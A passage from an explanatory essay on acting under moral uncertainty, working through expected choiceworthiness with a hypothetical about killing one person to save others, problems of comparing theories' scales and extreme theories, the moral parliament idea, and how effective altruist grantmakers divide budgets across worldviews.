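- *Refraining*: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0 = 0

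Mara should refrain, although she thinks utilitarianism is probably true and that it requires her to kill him. To go ahead, she would need to be more than 92.6% confident in utilitarianism.

As the number of people saved by killing one rises above five, her answer eventually changes. At 0.6 confidence, the expected score turns positive when 35 people would be saved, because 0.6 × 34 is 20.4. She will behave like a moderate deontologist, who accepts a constraint against killing unless enough lives are at stake. Her threshold is less arbitrary than a deontologist's because it follows from her confidence in each theory and from how wrong killing is on the rights theory, though she can't be precise about either.

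The method also gives reasons to people who think utilitarianism is probably false. Omar is only 0.3 confident in utilitarianism and thinks it is permissible to spend £3,000 on a new kitchen. If his other theories treat giving the money to a malaria charity as optional but admirable, they give him no moral reason against donating, and his 0.3 confidence in utilitarianism, which requires the donation, gives him a reason to donate. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord warn against drawing such conclusions too quickly, because people must consider every theory they find plausible. Omar, for example, might also give some weight to the view that he owes the money to his children.

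### Comparing scales

The calculation about Chuck assumes that a score of 4 on one theory and −50 on the other are in the same units. Utilitarians measure in wellbeing, or here in lives. A rights theorist can say that murder is much worse than breaking a promise, but nothing in her theory has to say how many deaths a murder equals. Mara's choice depends on the exchange rate:

| How many lives the wrong of killing Chuck equals | Expected score of killing him | What Mara should do |
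|---|---|---|
| 50 | −17.6 | Refrain |
| 6 | 0 | Either |
| 5 | +0.4 | Kill |

One solution is to find a judgment the theories share. If a utilitarian and a rights theorist agree about how bad it is for a stranger to die in an accident, they can use that as a common unit and ask how many such deaths the rights theorist would allow rather than commit a murder. This works for moderate deontologists, who have an answer, but not for those who think that no number of deaths would justify murder, or that we can't add up deaths at all.

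Another solution is to rescale the theories so that their scores are equally spread out, which prevents a theory from gaining influence just because its numbers are bigger. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord recommend a version of this for theories whose units can't otherwise be compared. The result depends on which acts are included when measuring the spread. If Mara includes only her two options, killing Chuck scores +1 on utilitarianism and −1 on the rights theory, and the total is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 in favour of killing him. If she also includes many everyday choices, killing him will score as extremely bad on the rights theory but only slightly good on utilitarianism, so she should probably refrain.

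Some philosophers avoid comparing scales by telling people to act on whichever theory they find most probable. Mara would then kill Chuck at 0.6 confidence in utilitarianism and refrain at 0.4, however terrible the rights theorist considers murder. That seems reckless, like driving round a blind bend because the road is probably clear.

Elizabeth Harman argues that what we ought to do depends on which moral claims are true, not on how confident we are in them, and that someone who does wrong because she sincerely believes a false theory can still be blameworthy. She may be right about blame, but her view doesn't help Mara, who has to decide before she knows which theory is true.

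### Theories that swamp the rest

Mara may also give a tiny probability to a theory with enormous stakes. Suppose she is 0.1% confident that killing an innocent person is infinitely wrong. The expected score of killing one person to save a billion is then minus infinity, however confident she is in other theories. If she also gives 0.1% to a theory on which letting people die is infinitely wrong, killing the one and letting the billion die both score minus infinity, and the method gives no answer.

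The problem also arises with finite values. In the earlier example of one grant and three causes, reducing extinction risk was worth 32,000 years of life if only people now alive count, and about 7 million if future people count too. A foundation that is only 5% confident in the second view would calculate an expected value of 0.95 × 32,000 + 0.05 × 7,000,000, or about 380,000 years. Because that is nearly four times the value of the project for hens, the foundation would fund the work on extinction risk on the strength of a view that its staff consider 95% likely to be false.

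MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord answer that ordinary decisions under uncertainty have the same problem, since a tiny chance of an infinite reward can outweigh everything else, as in Pascal's argument for believing in God. So the problem isn't unique to their method. But a donor who uses the method still has to decide how to handle extreme theories, and she can't get the answer from expected choiceworthiness itself.

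One alternative is a *moral parliament*, which Ord developed with the philosopher Nick Bostrom. You imagine that each theory has delegates in proportion to your confidence in it, and that they bargain over what you should do. A utilitarian delegation with 60% of the seats might let the others protect Chuck in exchange for their votes on charity, since killing him would gain only four lives. A delegation with 0.1% of the seats could not dictate the result, however much it thought was at stake. But nobody has settled how the delegates would bargain, and different bargaining rules give different results.

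### What effective altruist organisations do

Organisations in the movement mostly divide money between outlooks rather than calculate an expected score for each act. In 2016 Coefficient Giving adopted a policy of *worldview diversification*, under which its staff put substantial resources behind each of several outlooks they find plausible, even if a single calculation would favour just one. One such outlook gives great weight to animals, and another to the far future. In 2025 it still spent large sums both on technical AI safety and through GiveWell. This policy prevents any one theory from taking the whole budget, but the amounts also depend on the available projects and its donors' wishes, so nobody can use them to work out how confident the staff are in each outlook.

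Rethink Priorities comes closest to applying the academic work. In 2024 it released a moral parliament tool, in which users choose how many delegates each outlook has and which rule turns the delegates' preferences into a budget. Its staff now use 14 sets of beliefs for a similar purpose in their own grantmaking.

GiveWell's staff have to compare different kinds of benefits, such as saving a child's life and doubling a poor family's income. To do this, they have drawn on surveys of donors, staff, and people in Kenya and Ghana who live in similar poverty to the people its charities help. This is closer to giving weight to other people's judgments, as Elga recommends, than to weighing moral theories. The people surveyed in Africa also have a kind of knowledge about poverty that philosophers lack.

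All these methods are for choosing between good uses of money. A rights theorist would not think a bigger share of the budget could make up for a fraud or a murder, and a method that divides a budget cannot represent her objection. Organisations that want to take that objection seriously need rules about what their staff may not do that apply whichever outlook a grant comes from.
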